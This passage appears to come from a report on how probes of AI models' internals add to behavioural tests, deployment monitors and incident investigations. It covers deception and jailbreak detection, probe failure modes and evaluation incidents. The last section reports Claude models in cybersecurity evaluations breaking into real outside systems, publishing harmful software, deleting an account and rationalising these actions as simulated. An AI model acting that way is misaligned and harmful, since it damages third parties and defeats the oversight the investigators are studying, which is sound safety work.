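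A probe that performs well by itself may add nothing to a monitor that already has access to the text. To measure what a probe adds, Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim (2025), in *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*, compared a monitor given only the text with one also given the probe's score for each token. They called the difference in performance the black-to-white performance boost, and described the boosts from existing deception probes as "weak but encouraging".

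Later work on other tasks has also found modest gains. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), adding a probe's score to a text-based classifier raised its AUROC by about 0.04, from 0.78 for a 4-billion-parameter model and 0.77 for an 8-billion-parameter model.

In July 2026, 19 teams competed to build the best detector of lies by AI models. The research group EleutherAI reports in its *aletheia retrospective* that its detector had an average AUROC of 0.926 without access to the models' internals and 0.945 with it. With access, the AUROC of the team that led at the end rose from roughly 0.95 to 0.97. Both teams had refined their methods against the same public scores, so the absolute figures may be too high.

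Activations probably contributed only part of EleutherAI's gain. The internal signal used on every transcript was the probability the model gave to "no" rather than "yes" when asked whether its reply had been honest, which requires only grey-box access. The activation probe counted only when the transcript included tool use and the text monitor had found no factual claim to check. EleutherAI restricted the probe because each of the five it tested scored lies lower than honest answers on at least one unfamiliar dataset. Averaging the scores with fixed weights would have let such a probe distort good judgements by the text monitor. Even with these restrictions, adding internal signals lowered the AUROC for one model on the harder dataset from 0.923 to 0.905.

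The gain was larger in a study of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety rules. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested detectors on about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers, with each detector set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. A weighted average of the scores from a probe and a small text classifier stopped substantially more attacks than either did alone. Combining two text classifiers helped much less, and their scores were more strongly correlated than those of the probe and the text classifier. The researchers chose the weights using the test data, which favours the combination, but equal weights did almost as well. Anthropic uses a weighted combination of this kind in a staged filter for live traffic.

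How much a probe adds depends on how good the text monitor already is, as *Auditing the Judge* (2026) reports for probes and language model judges that look for errors in reasoning. The measured difference between a probe and a text monitor also depends on the metric. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested monitors on agents that secretly carried out a harmful side task. Their best probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, slightly above the 97.7% of the strongest monitor that read only the agents' actions. But at a false alarm rate of 1%, their best probe on one large Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after sabotage began than a text monitor built on another large model, Kimi K3. They did not combine the two kinds of monitor, so these figures do not measure the gain from using both.

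Internal evidence should help most when a model's outputs give few signs of a problem. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) examines financial questions to which a model gave the same answer eight times in a row. On these questions, the best single output signal detected errors with an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.63, while a probe of the model's internals reached 0.68 to 0.77. If people could review only 20% of one model's answers, ranking them by the probe's score would catch 45% of all errors, compared with 38% for a classifier that combined several output signals. The probe's AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.16 on a second set of financial questions, so its advantage may not carry over to new tasks.

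A probe can separate lies from honest statements even when the text is identical. Hollinsworth and colleagues had two models deny the same hidden goal, which only one of them had. The probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995, while a monitor reading only the text would have had no way to distinguish them. Text monitors can sometimes do better than chance on identical replies, however. When EleutherAI gave three language model judges the same "I don't know" reply to different trivia questions, the judges spotted the lies with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76, apparently by using their own ability to answer each question as a guide to whether the other model could. This would not help detect a hidden goal that only one model has.

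A combined classifier can rank cases well and still give poor probabilities. In *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), combining activations with other signals produced the highest AUROC but also the largest calibration error, which is the gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies (0.171, compared with 0.091 for a simpler measure of the model's uncertainty). The developer should recalibrate the combined score before anyone uses it in a risk estimate.

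### One probability from both kinds of evidence

An assessor who has test results and an internal scan, but no large collection of labelled cases, can update the probability that a hazard exists one finding at a time. The calculation is easiest with odds, which are the probability that the hazard exists divided by the probability that it does not. For each new finding, the assessor multiplies the current odds by that finding's likelihood ratio.

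The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the company thinks there is a 10% chance that its coding agent has a hidden fault that appears only in a particular context. If the fault exists, the tests find no problem with probability 0.60, because they may never create that context. If it does not exist, they find no problem with probability 0.98. When the tests find no problem, the chance of a fault therefore falls to 6.4%. The company then runs an internal scan, and each of the last three rows starts from that 6.4%.

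| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability of the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 0.111 | 10% |
| Clean tests | 0.60/0.98 ≈ 0.61 | 0.068 | 6.4% |
| Clean tests and a clean scan with independent errors | 0.30/0.90 ≈ 0.33 | 0.023 | 2.2% |
| Clean tests and a clean scan that tends to miss what the tests missed | 0.60/0.90 ≈ 0.67 | 0.045 | 4.3% |
| Clean tests and a flag from the scan with independent errors | 0.70/0.10 = 7 | 0.476 | 32% |

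The same pair of clean results can leave a 2.2% or 4.3% probability of a fault, depending on how much the errors overlap. A flag raises the probability fivefold, but the fault is still more likely absent than present. If the starting probability were 1% instead of 10%, the probability after clean tests and a flag would be only about 4%.

The full formula shows where the overlap comes in:

final odds = starting odds × *P*(tests clean | fault)/*P*(tests clean | no fault) × *P*(scan clean | fault, tests clean)/*P*(scan clean | no fault, tests clean)

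The second ratio applies only to cases where the tests found no fault. The assessor therefore needs to know how often the scan misses faults that the tests missed. A tool's published miss rate normally covers all known faults, including easy ones that the tests would have caught.

### Why the errors overlap

Engineers who assess nuclear power stations have faced the same problem. They sometimes support a safety claim with two separate arguments, called legs, such as testing and a mathematical proof. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, worked out how much the second leg adds. In their example, each leg would justify 90% confidence if its assumptions were true, and each has a 10% chance of resting on false assumptions. One leg therefore gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. With two legs, and cautious assumptions about what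 they prove together,

confidence = 0.9 × (1 − *r*)

where *r* is the chance that both sets of assumptions are false. If *r* is 1%, as it would be under independence, confidence rises to 89.1%. If *r* is 5%, it rises only to 85.5%, and if *r* is 10%, the second leg adds nothing. Bloomfield and Littlewood expected some overlap in practice, because discovering one false assumption suggests that the engineers do not understand the system well.

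Adding a second line of evidence can lower confidence. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, give one example in which testing and proof each leave about 12% doubt but together leave 4.5%. In another, the system passes 10,006 tests, and adding a successful proof reduces confidence from 99.96% to 96.7%. The proof is relative to a written specification, and their model assumes that a proof is certain to succeed if the specification is wrong. A successful proof therefore makes a wrong specification more likely, which lowers confidence in the system. Littlewood and Wright are unsure whether experts would ever hold beliefs like those in the second example. But the point applies to any instrument that could be broken, because a scan that has never flagged anything may be faulty. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying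 Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, have since proposed a general method for calculating confidence in such arguments.

Behavioural tests and internal scans of an AI model can miss the same problem if they use the same inputs. Neither would reveal the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers if no input mentioned the user's employer. The model that steered enterprise customers towards one cloud provider would also pass both if the assessor posed only as a free user.

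A second reason is that some cases are hard for every assessor. In *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026), two AI agents triaged 82,332 cases, and each was wrong about a fifth of the time. Both were wrong in 13.4% of cases, compared with the 3.8% expected if their errors were independent. More than 90% of the dangerous underestimates that remained came from cases where the agents agreed, so a system that referred only disagreements to a human would have missed them.

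Examining models' internals does not automatically make their errors less correlated. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) compared 15 models that judged whether statements were true. Using probes in place of the models' written answers reduced the share of false statements that both models in a pair accepted from 13.3% to 9.1%. This was because the probes were more accurate; their errors were at least as correlated as those of the written answers (0.28 against 0.25).

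These pairs consisted of two different models, whereas an assessor would combine the text and internals of one model. Cunningham and colleagues studied a case closer to the assessor's and found a lower correlation between probe and text classifier, which is more encouraging. But their result concerns jailbreaks, and the correlation may not be the same for hidden faults in a coding agent.

### Measuring the overlap with planted faults

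Auditing games usually report how many faults each tool finds. To measure how often behavioural tests and an internal scan miss the same faults, researchers need to run both on the same set of planted faults and record which ones neither finds.

Suppose the company plants 100 different faults in copies of the coding agent's model. The tests miss 60 of them. The scan misses 36 of those 60 but only 4 of the 40 that the tests caught, so its overall miss rate is 40%. An assessor who assumed that the two methods miss faults independently would use this 40% and put the probability of a fault at 2.9% after two clean results. The correct figure to use is the scan's miss rate among faults the tests missed, which is 36/60, or 60%, and gives the 4.3% in the table.

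Gorbett and colleagues use a standard formula for shared errors that makes such results easier to compare:

share that both miss = *m*₁*m*₂ + ρ√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. In the example, the share of faults that both methods miss is 0.36. It would be 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 if the misses were independent, so ρ is 0.5. If one method misses 10% of faults and the other 5%, the share that both miss could range from 0.5%, if the misses are independent, to 5%, if the weaker method also misses every fault that the better one misses.

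A hundred faults give only a rough estimate. With 36 misses out of 60, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 47% and 72%, which puts the final probability between 3.4% and 5.2%. The company also needs to run the tests and the scan on unaltered copies of the model, to find out whether both raise false alarms on the same copies.

A single average correlation may also hide important differences. When an AI model checks code, its mistakes on memory errors might be independent of those made by the model that wrote the code, but both models might make the same mistakes about who has permission to do what. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which concerns AI models that write and check software, recommends reporting the correlation separately for each class of fault and measuring it again after every change of model. The same advice makes sense for a scan and a test suite.

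Planted faults may not overlap in the same way as natural ones, so the assessor should try several values of ρ and see whether the decision changes. Gorbett and colleagues can also find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They show both judges a statement and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If both judges accept both statements, they share at least one error. This test gives a minimum count of shared errors, because it misses cases where both judges consistently believe the same false statement.

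### What to do when the sources disagree

When internal and behavioural evidence disagree, the right response depends on which one contains signs of a problem, so averaging them is usually a poor approach. These rules would cover the main cases for the coding agent.

| Behavioural evidence | Internal evidence | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| The agent damages work in a test that engineers can repeat | The scan is clean | Treat the hazard as confirmed, and count the case as a miss when estimating the scan's reliability. |
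| The tests are clean | The scan flags a fault | Test the suspected situation directly. If the possible harm is severe, add a temporary safeguard while the tests run. |
| The agent behaves well | Activations suggest that it recognised a test | Do not use the result as a failure rate for real use. Repeat the test with more realistic sessions or with the suspicion suppressed. |
| The agent's written reasoning gives one cause for a failure | Activations suggest another | Change each suspected cause separately and see which change prevents the failure. |
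| Failures stop after retraining | The internal sign of the fault remains | Keep the hazard in the log and test it with unfamiliar triggers and wording. |

The first rule is that a clean scan can't outweigh damage that engineers can reproduce. Bloomfield and Littlewood note that a single test failure refutes a proof that such failures are impossible. A clean scan is much weaker evidence than a proof.

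A flag should not stay open forever either. In the odds example, the flag raised the probability of a fault to 32%. Suppose the company writes new tests for the suspected situation, which would expose the fault 80% of the time if it existed, even though the earlier tests had missed it. If the new tests find nothing, the likelihood ratio is 0.20/0.98 and the probability falls to about 9%. That is close to the original 10%, so the company can decide whether it needs a permanent safeguard on the same basis as before the scan.

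### Should outcome tests always decide?

There is a good case for using outcome tests to settle every disagreement between internal and behavioural evidence. Behaviour causes the harm, and anyone can repeat a test and count the failures. Internal evidence needs interpretation, so a developer can choose a convenient reading or explain away an awkward one. Interpretability tools raise false alarms, and in *AuditBench* the best black-box tools beat all of the white-box ones. Relying on outcome tests would also stop companies from delaying a sound model because of a feature with an alarming label.

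The argument for always letting outcome tests decide is convincing when a model fails a test. It is weaker when the model passes, because the assessor must then infer from its good behaviour in the tests what it will do elsewhere. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), by a team at the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that evaluations cannot be trusted to show a model's real dispositions without a reliable way to detect deception. That may be too strong for ordinary failures, which tests built from real usage predict fairly well. But in some scenarios Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved only when researchers suppressed its suspicion of being tested. If outcome tests always decided, an assessor would have to ignore this reason to doubt the model's good results, unless the run with suppressed suspicion also counted as an outcome test. In that case, internal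 evidence would already have influenced the decision by determining which test to run.

A more defensible rule treats warnings and clean scans differently. An internal warning can justify more tests or a temporary safeguard even if nobody has yet seen the failure. A clean scan should lower the estimated risk only by as much as the scan's measured miss rate justifies, and that rate should be measured on faults that the tests also missed. If nobody has measured it, the company should keep the 6.4% estimate from the tests and not claim the 2.2%.

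## What can monitoring of internals add once a system is in use?

After release, the coding agent works in real repositories, with its users' vague requests and locked files, rather than in situations that testers built because they guessed those would matter. It also runs many more sessions than it did in testing, so failures that were too rare to appear in tests may occur. The company can also compare its risk estimate with what happens. But nobody can read a million sessions, so the company needs a filter that uses little compute to select which ones are worth reading.

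A language model could read the text of every session, but this check would depend on what the agent writes down. Anthropic's interpretability team now considers it more urgent to monitor activations directly, partly because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

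### What a probe costs

A model already computes its activations to produce the next token, so a probe that reads them adds only its own small computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. Running a separate 4-billion-parameter model as a monitor takes about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many.

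Connecting probes to a live server is harder than computing their outputs, because servers process many users' requests in one batch and a single computation mixes activations from different sessions. *Undercurrent* (2026) describes software that separates the activations by session, sends each session's activations to its own probe, and can stop a session when the probe raises an alert.

### Probes on realistic inputs

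In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to recognise conversations in which a mistake could do significant harm, such as requests for medical advice. GPT-4o wrote the training examples. On six other datasets, including medical notes and conversations with tool use, the best probes averaged an AUROC above 0.91. They performed comparably to monitors built from medium-sized language models, with about a millionth of the computation.

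At a threshold that flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes ones, and the best language model caught 55%. Neither is accurate enough to block conversations by itself, but a company could use a probe to select which ones to examine further. Training the probe on just 32 more labelled examples from the setting where it would be used improved it significantly, so a company could retrain its probe on the first sessions it reviews.

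McKenzie and colleagues also tested a staged design, in which a language model checks the conversations whose probe scores are closest to the median. This worked well, but half of their test conversations were high-stakes, so the median was close to the boundary between high-stakes and other conversations. In the coding agent's traffic, the median session would be ordinary, so the company should send the sessions with the highest scores to the language model instead.

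Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that probes can fail on long inputs. Using short prompts, they trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They then placed harmful requests in prompts of up to about a million tokens, mostly code from public repositories.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed |
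|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% |
| Attention probe, learned weighting of tokens | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% |
| Probe chosen by Kramár and colleagues | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% |

Averaging a probe's scores over a long prompt can hide a short harmful passage. Suppose each of 50 harmful tokens scores +10 and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is 4.5 and the probe flags the prompt. In a prompt of 100,000 tokens, the average is about −0.99 and the probe doesn't flag it. The chosen probe instead computes a weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest, which is +10 for both prompts.

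Taking the maximum creates the opposite problem, because a longer prompt has more chances to produce a high score by accident. One probe that used the highest-scoring single tokens flagged 44% of ordinary long prompts. Training on long prompts also solved the problem but made training 22 times more expensive. The coding agent's company would face the same choice, since one bad command can occur in the middle of a long session.

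The chosen probe also missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, compared with 21% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending Flash only the 8% of prompts on which the probe was least certain gave a lower total error than using either alone, at about one fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on everything. The margins of error are wide. Google used these findings to deploy probes in Gemini. The study covered only what users ask for, so it is weak evidence about detecting an agent that does damage on an innocent request.

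Cunningham and colleagues measured how much computation a similar staged system used on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the full system used about one-fortieth of the computation of a single classifier that checks every exchange. The full system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal.

Comparing the 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% published for an earlier version of Anthropic's filter overstates the improvement. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused 0.073% of queries, and two of their designs that use more compute refused less than 0.04%. Because some of the refused queries may have been genuine attacks, the 0.05% gives only an upper limit on false alarms, which is 500 innocent queries refused per million.

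### A bank's monitor for agents

The coding agent needs a monitor that assesses the model's actions before it takes them. Tatsat and Shater developed one at Barclays, which they describe in *Beyond the Black Box* (2026). It reads the model's activations just before each step, and one of its two probes rates the next tool call as low, medium or high risk. The researchers propose running high-risk calls in a sandbox, blocking them or requiring human approval.

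On OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, the risk probe was right 90.3% of the time. Always answering "low" would have scored 88.8%, because 876 of the 987 test calls were low-risk. The probe caught 49 of the 69 high-risk calls and wrongly rated 20 other calls high-risk. The second probe estimates whether the agent needs a tool at all. It flagged about three quarters of the steps where the agent failed to use a tool it needed, but in a separate test it also gave false alarms on 23% of steps that needed none.

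Both probes read sparse autoencoder features, although probes on raw activations were more accurate on the main test data. Tatsat and Shater accepted the lower accuracy so that a reviewer could see which features had triggered an alert. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the strongest risk features concerned passwords and logins. The researchers had defined high-risk calls partly by authentication keywords, so the probe may have learned to detect the topic of authentication more than danger. The tests used public datasets, not the bank's own traffic, and *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue* (Mannix, 2026) describes the bank's system as a research setup.

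### False alarms when harm is rare

Suppose 100 of the coding agent's million sessions in a year are harmful. A probe flags 90% of these and 1% of the harmless sessions. In a second stage, a language model reads the full log of each flagged session. Of the sessions it reads, it flags 95% of the harmful ones and 2% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful sessions | Harmless sessions | Share that are harmful |
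|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the probe | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Flagged by both stages | about 86 | about 200 | 30% |

With the probe alone, more than 99 of every 100 alerts are false, even though its error rates look good. If a person needs ten minutes to review an alert, reviewing the probe's alerts would take about 1,700 hours a year. The second stage reduces this to about 48 hours and misses only four or five of the harmful sessions the probe flagged. It also takes little compute, because the language model reads only 1% of sessions.

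These figures assume that the two stages make independent errors. If both tend to misclassify the same sessions, such as those where the agent deletes its own temporary files, the second stage might wrongly flag 10% of the probe's false alerts instead of 2%. About 1,000 false alerts would then remain, and only 8% of alerts would be real.

The 1% must also refer to whole sessions. A probe that checks each step has many chances to raise a false alarm. If a session has 100 steps and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

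1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

To keep the false-alarm rate at 1% per session, the company would need a threshold that flags only about one harmless step in 10,000. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) argues that a good offline score doesn't by itself justify a claim about alarms, and that researchers should check what unit an alarm covers and whether its threshold carries over to new settings. The response to an alarm also needs testing, since one monitor cited in the paper had an AUROC of 0.94 but could make agents less successful when it intervened.

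### Correcting the risk estimate

The company's original estimate was 40 damaging sessions a year. Suppose that reviewers confirm 86 in the first year. Since both stages together catch 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5% of harmful sessions, the real number is probably about 86/0.855, or 100. The company can also update its estimate as the year goes on, using a standard formula from Bayesian statistics:

revised rate = (earlier cases + confirmed cases) ÷ (earlier sessions + monitored sessions × detection rate)

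The "earlier" terms set how much evidence the original estimate counts as. If it counts as 4 damaging sessions in 100,000, and reviewers confirm 7 cases among the first month's 83,000 sessions, the revised rate is about 64 in a million. After a full year the rate is about 94 in a million, and the original estimate has little effect on it.

This estimate is only as reliable as the detection rate, which the company probably measured on staged cases. Reading a random sample of unflagged sessions is a poor way to check that rate. Only about 14 of the almost one million unflagged sessions are harmful, so reviewers would have to read about 70,000 to find one. Complaints from colleagues are more useful. Suppose colleagues independently report 40 sessions that damaged their work, and the monitor had flagged 30 of them. The detection rate is then nearer 75%, and the estimated number of harmful sessions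 rises to about 115. This check would still miss damage that the monitor didn't flag and colleagues didn't notice.

The company can also use confirmed cases to check the other numbers in the estimate. It had assumed that it would fail to recover damaged work one time in 20. If it failed in 9 of the 86 confirmed cases, the expected number of permanent losses rises from 2 a year to about 10. These figures are harder to get if the monitor blocks actions, because a blocked deletion does no damage. The company would then have to replay the session on a disposable copy to find out what the agent would have done.

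The amount of work human reviewers can do usually limits monitoring. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a way to track a model's error rate with a small number of human labels and many labels from another model. In a test on a question-answering model, the method significantly shortened the average time to an alarm as the questions changed, and kept false alarms below the target of 15%. More accurate labelling models gave tighter estimates. This method doesn't need activations, but a probe helps by finding more of the rare cases that reviewers need to see.

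### When the model changes

A probe is trained on the activations of one version of a model, and an update can change those activations. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that most probes still worked after quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, but that fine-tuning often made probes unreliable. The activations usually still contained the information the probe was trained to detect, but it no longer lined up with the direction the probe was reading.

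*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Standard probes lost roughly 8 to 10 AUROC points after a small Qwen model was trained to refuse unsafe requests. The paper proposes probes that describe each activation by its relation to reference points, called anchors, instead of by its raw values. On a larger Qwen model, these probes lost only 0.1 to 1.2 points on average.

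A probe can fail even if its AUROC doesn't change, because an update may shift all the scores relative to a fixed threshold. Suppose the coding agent's probe scores follow one bell curve for harmless sessions and another, equally wide, for harmful ones. If an update lowers every score by half a standard deviation, the probe still ranks sessions as well as before. But at the old threshold, false alarms fall from 1% to about 0.2%, and detection falls from 90% to 78%. The company would see far fewer alerts and might conclude that the new model is safer, even though the probe would miss 22 harmful sessions a year instead of 10. An equal upward shift would more than triple the false alarms.

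*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) measured such shifts by running the same prompts before and after an update. With equal amounts of training, safety-oriented fine-tuning changed the probes' detection and false alarm rates more than general fine-tuning did. This complicates risk treatment, because retraining the company's agent to stop it from damaging colleagues' work may also disturb the probe that is supposed to show whether the retraining succeeded.

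The company should keep a set of labelled sessions and run the probe on them after every change to the weights, before relying on its alerts again. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* suggests first trying to realign the new activations with the old ones, which needs no labels, and retraining the probe only if that fails. The company should also start a new count of confirmed cases for each model version, because the old rate describes a model no longer in use.

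### Privacy and coverage

A probe can score a session without anyone reading it, but an alert usually leads to someone reading the log. In the base rate example, a language model would read about 10,000 harmless sessions a year and staff would read 200. Saving activations instead of text would not remove the privacy problem, because an activation verbaliser can describe what the model was processing. McKenzie and colleagues also warn that probes for sensitive attributes, such as a user's vulnerabilities, could make manipulation or surveillance easier. The company could reduce these risks by storing only scores for unflagged sessions and limiting who can open the flagged ones.

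If the company has only black-box access to its coding agent, it depends on the developer to run the probe and share the alerts.

McKenzie and colleagues point out that someone has to decide in advance which concepts to monitor and collect training data for each, so an overlooked risk goes unmonitored. A probe trained on edits to other people's files might raise no alert if the agent began copying passwords into its logs. To find such hazards, the company would still need to examine a random sample of sessions with a more open-ended method, such as a sparse autoencoder, or have people read them.

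## What can internals tell investigators after an incident?

Some hazards are discovered only when they cause harm. Investigators then know that the failure is possible, but not what caused it or whether it will happen again. With an AI system, they can rerun the same model from any point in the record. Investigators who work for the developer can also examine the model's activations.

Anthropic did both in 2026, after four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' computer systems. The incidents happened during cybersecurity evaluations, not during customer use. Each model was working on a capture-the-flag exercise, which required it to find information hidden on a practice network. As is standard in such tests, Anthropic ran the models without the safeguards that block cyberattacks in its released products. The models were told they had no internet access, but a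 configuration error had left them connected. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic ran the evaluations with Irregular, an outside testing company.

| Model | What happened in the exercise | What the model did outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It reached the internet early on and planned to get the answer through a public software repository | Published harmful software that 15 outside machines installed, then entered a security company's live database |
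| An internal research model | The practice target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system, and stopped after recognising a real company |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | It could not find the answer on the practice target | Attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one; in the most aggressive run, it downloaded user data and deleted an account |
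| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its target unreachable, and the command for giving up did not work | Broke into an outside organisation's system and read one person's personal information |

Anthropic believes that the 15 machines all belonged to security companies that install new software in isolation to check it.

### How the first account changed

Anthropic reported three incidents on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), after searching about 141,000 evaluation runs. It began the search after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident on 21 July. Anthropic considered the three incidents closer to operational failures than to faults in the models. The models had regularly called the internet a simulation in their written reasoning, so they appeared to have attacked real systems by mistake.

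In September, Anthropic revised this explanation. It now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and to recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also said it should not have relied only on what the models wrote to make such strong claims about what they believed.

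In August, Anthropic found the fourth incident in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Dividing the seven runs involved by 481 million would not give a meaningful failure rate, because only 9.2 million of those transcripts showed signs of internet access, and few would have given a model a comparable reason to misuse that access.

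### Reading the reasoning and asking questions

Anthropic mainly read each model's actions and written reasoning. Mythos 5 described 72% of the evidence it received as part of a simulation and did not address whether another 27% was simulated. It clearly recognised signs of the real internet in only about 1% of cases. In one of these, it wrote that publishing its software on the real repository would not be acceptable, then concluded that the internet was probably simulated and went ahead.

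When Anthropic showed the same evidence to fresh copies of Mythos 5, one piece at a time and without the earlier transcript, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. The model could evidently recognise evidence of real systems, so something in the context of the task had changed how it interpreted that evidence. The gap was smaller for the internal research model, which had labelled 31% of the evidence as real during the incident, compared with 66% when fresh copies saw it out of context.

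The investigators also cut transcripts off at various points and inserted a question. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to its plan, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. By the time it published the software, almost none did. It acknowledged possible harm more often when told the question was private (27% of answers against 13%). When it admitted some chance of harm and the investigators asked why it was continuing, it usually withdrew the admission, and it stopped or reduced its actions only 7% of the time.

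These answers give investigators reason to doubt the model's stated confidence. But the answers depend on how the investigators word the question, and they are still the model's own account of itself, the kind of evidence that misled Anthropic in July.

### Resampling as a causal test

Resampling tests what a model would have done if the situation had been slightly different:

1. Investigators copy the transcript up to a decision that matters.
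2. They change one thing, such as a tool's reply or the opening words of the model's reasoning.
3. They let the model continue many times, with another model simulating the tools' replies.
4. They compare how often it takes the harmful action with and without the change.

If Mythos 5 had attacked real systems only because it thought they were simulated, evidence that they were real should have reduced the attacks.

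| Model | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to its plan | Signs that the systems are real | Statements that they might be real rose from about 11% to 88%; actions outside the exercise stayed at about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A line stating outright that the system is on the public internet | It never published the software by the original route, but looked for a simulated way to do so in 22% of runs |
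| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company has existed for years | Actions against the company barely changed, from 69% to 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access is not permitted | Actions fell to 23%, almost all of which only read data |
| Opus 4.7 | A message from the operator prohibiting access | No further actions |

The edits changed what Mythos 5 wrote about its situation by 77 percentage points but didn't change what it did, so its behaviour at that point can't have depended mainly on its stated belief. Opus 4.7, by contrast, already described the company as real but assumed that it had permission, and it mostly stopped once the transcript contradicted that assumption. A single explanation for both incidents would have led to the wrong safeguard for one of them.

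Anthropic also inserted a reminder that only systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when three turns of its own work followed the reminder. Without a reminder, it never stopped. This suggests that a model's own recent actions make it more likely to continue on the same course.

The internal research model's decision to stop looks less reassuring because, when Anthropic resampled from that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. If every ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If the chances are strongly correlated, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which assumption is closer to the truth. However, when the instructions offered a clear way to give up without penalty, the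 model always took it within four turns of losing its target.

An outside investigator could do resampling without access to activations, using the transcript and an interface that lets them edit the model's earlier turns. Its main weakness is that edited transcripts and simulated replies may not match the original situation. The transcript may also already contain the model's bad behaviour, which could make the model more likely to continue it.

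### What the activations added

Anthropic used two tools, an activation verbaliser and the template lens, to look for differences between what the models wrote and what their activations represented. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word in a large body of text.

The template lens showed elevated words of doubt, such as "probably", at 11.6% of token positions in sentences where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, only about 1.4 times the 8.2% rate in matched control text. The verbaliser's descriptions indicated a real environment at 44 of the 234 actions (19%) where the model called it simulated, even though the nearby text did not raise that possibility. Some of these descriptions are ambiguous. One refers to a "real" payment page that loaded, which might mean only that the page worked. It would help to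 know how often the verbaliser uses such words when a model is actually in a simulation.

Anthropic also applied the verbaliser to answers in which Mythos 5 had called its actions harmless. In 4% of these answers, its descriptions repeatedly mentioned rationalisation, for example that the model was "building a justification for continuing". But the model was writing an argument for continuing, so the description may simply summarise the text.

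For the internal research model, the same signal appeared in 10 of 210 answers where the model said it would not attack a real target but carried on anyway. Anthropic found no reliable signal in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. The comparison is useful, but how much it shows depends on the number of such answers. If there were only 15, for instance, a signal with a true rate of 5% would be absent from all of them almost half the time.

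Anthropic says the internal evidence only "weakly" suggests a mismatch between Mythos 5's statements and its internal state, and calls this evidence inconclusive on its own. It trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them, and is less certain about both resampling and interpretability. Even so, the revised conclusion depends more on resampling than on the activations. Resampling showed that the model's behaviour did not follow its stated belief, whereas the activations gave some support to a conclusion already reached through the other methods.

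Investigators could in principle use the activations to determine whether Mythos 5 misjudged its situation or represented the truth internally while writing something else, which other methods have not settled. The difference matters for safeguards because a probe for unspoken doubt could serve as an alarm only in the second case. In the first, there would be no doubt to detect. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

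### A separate investigation at the UK AI Security Institute

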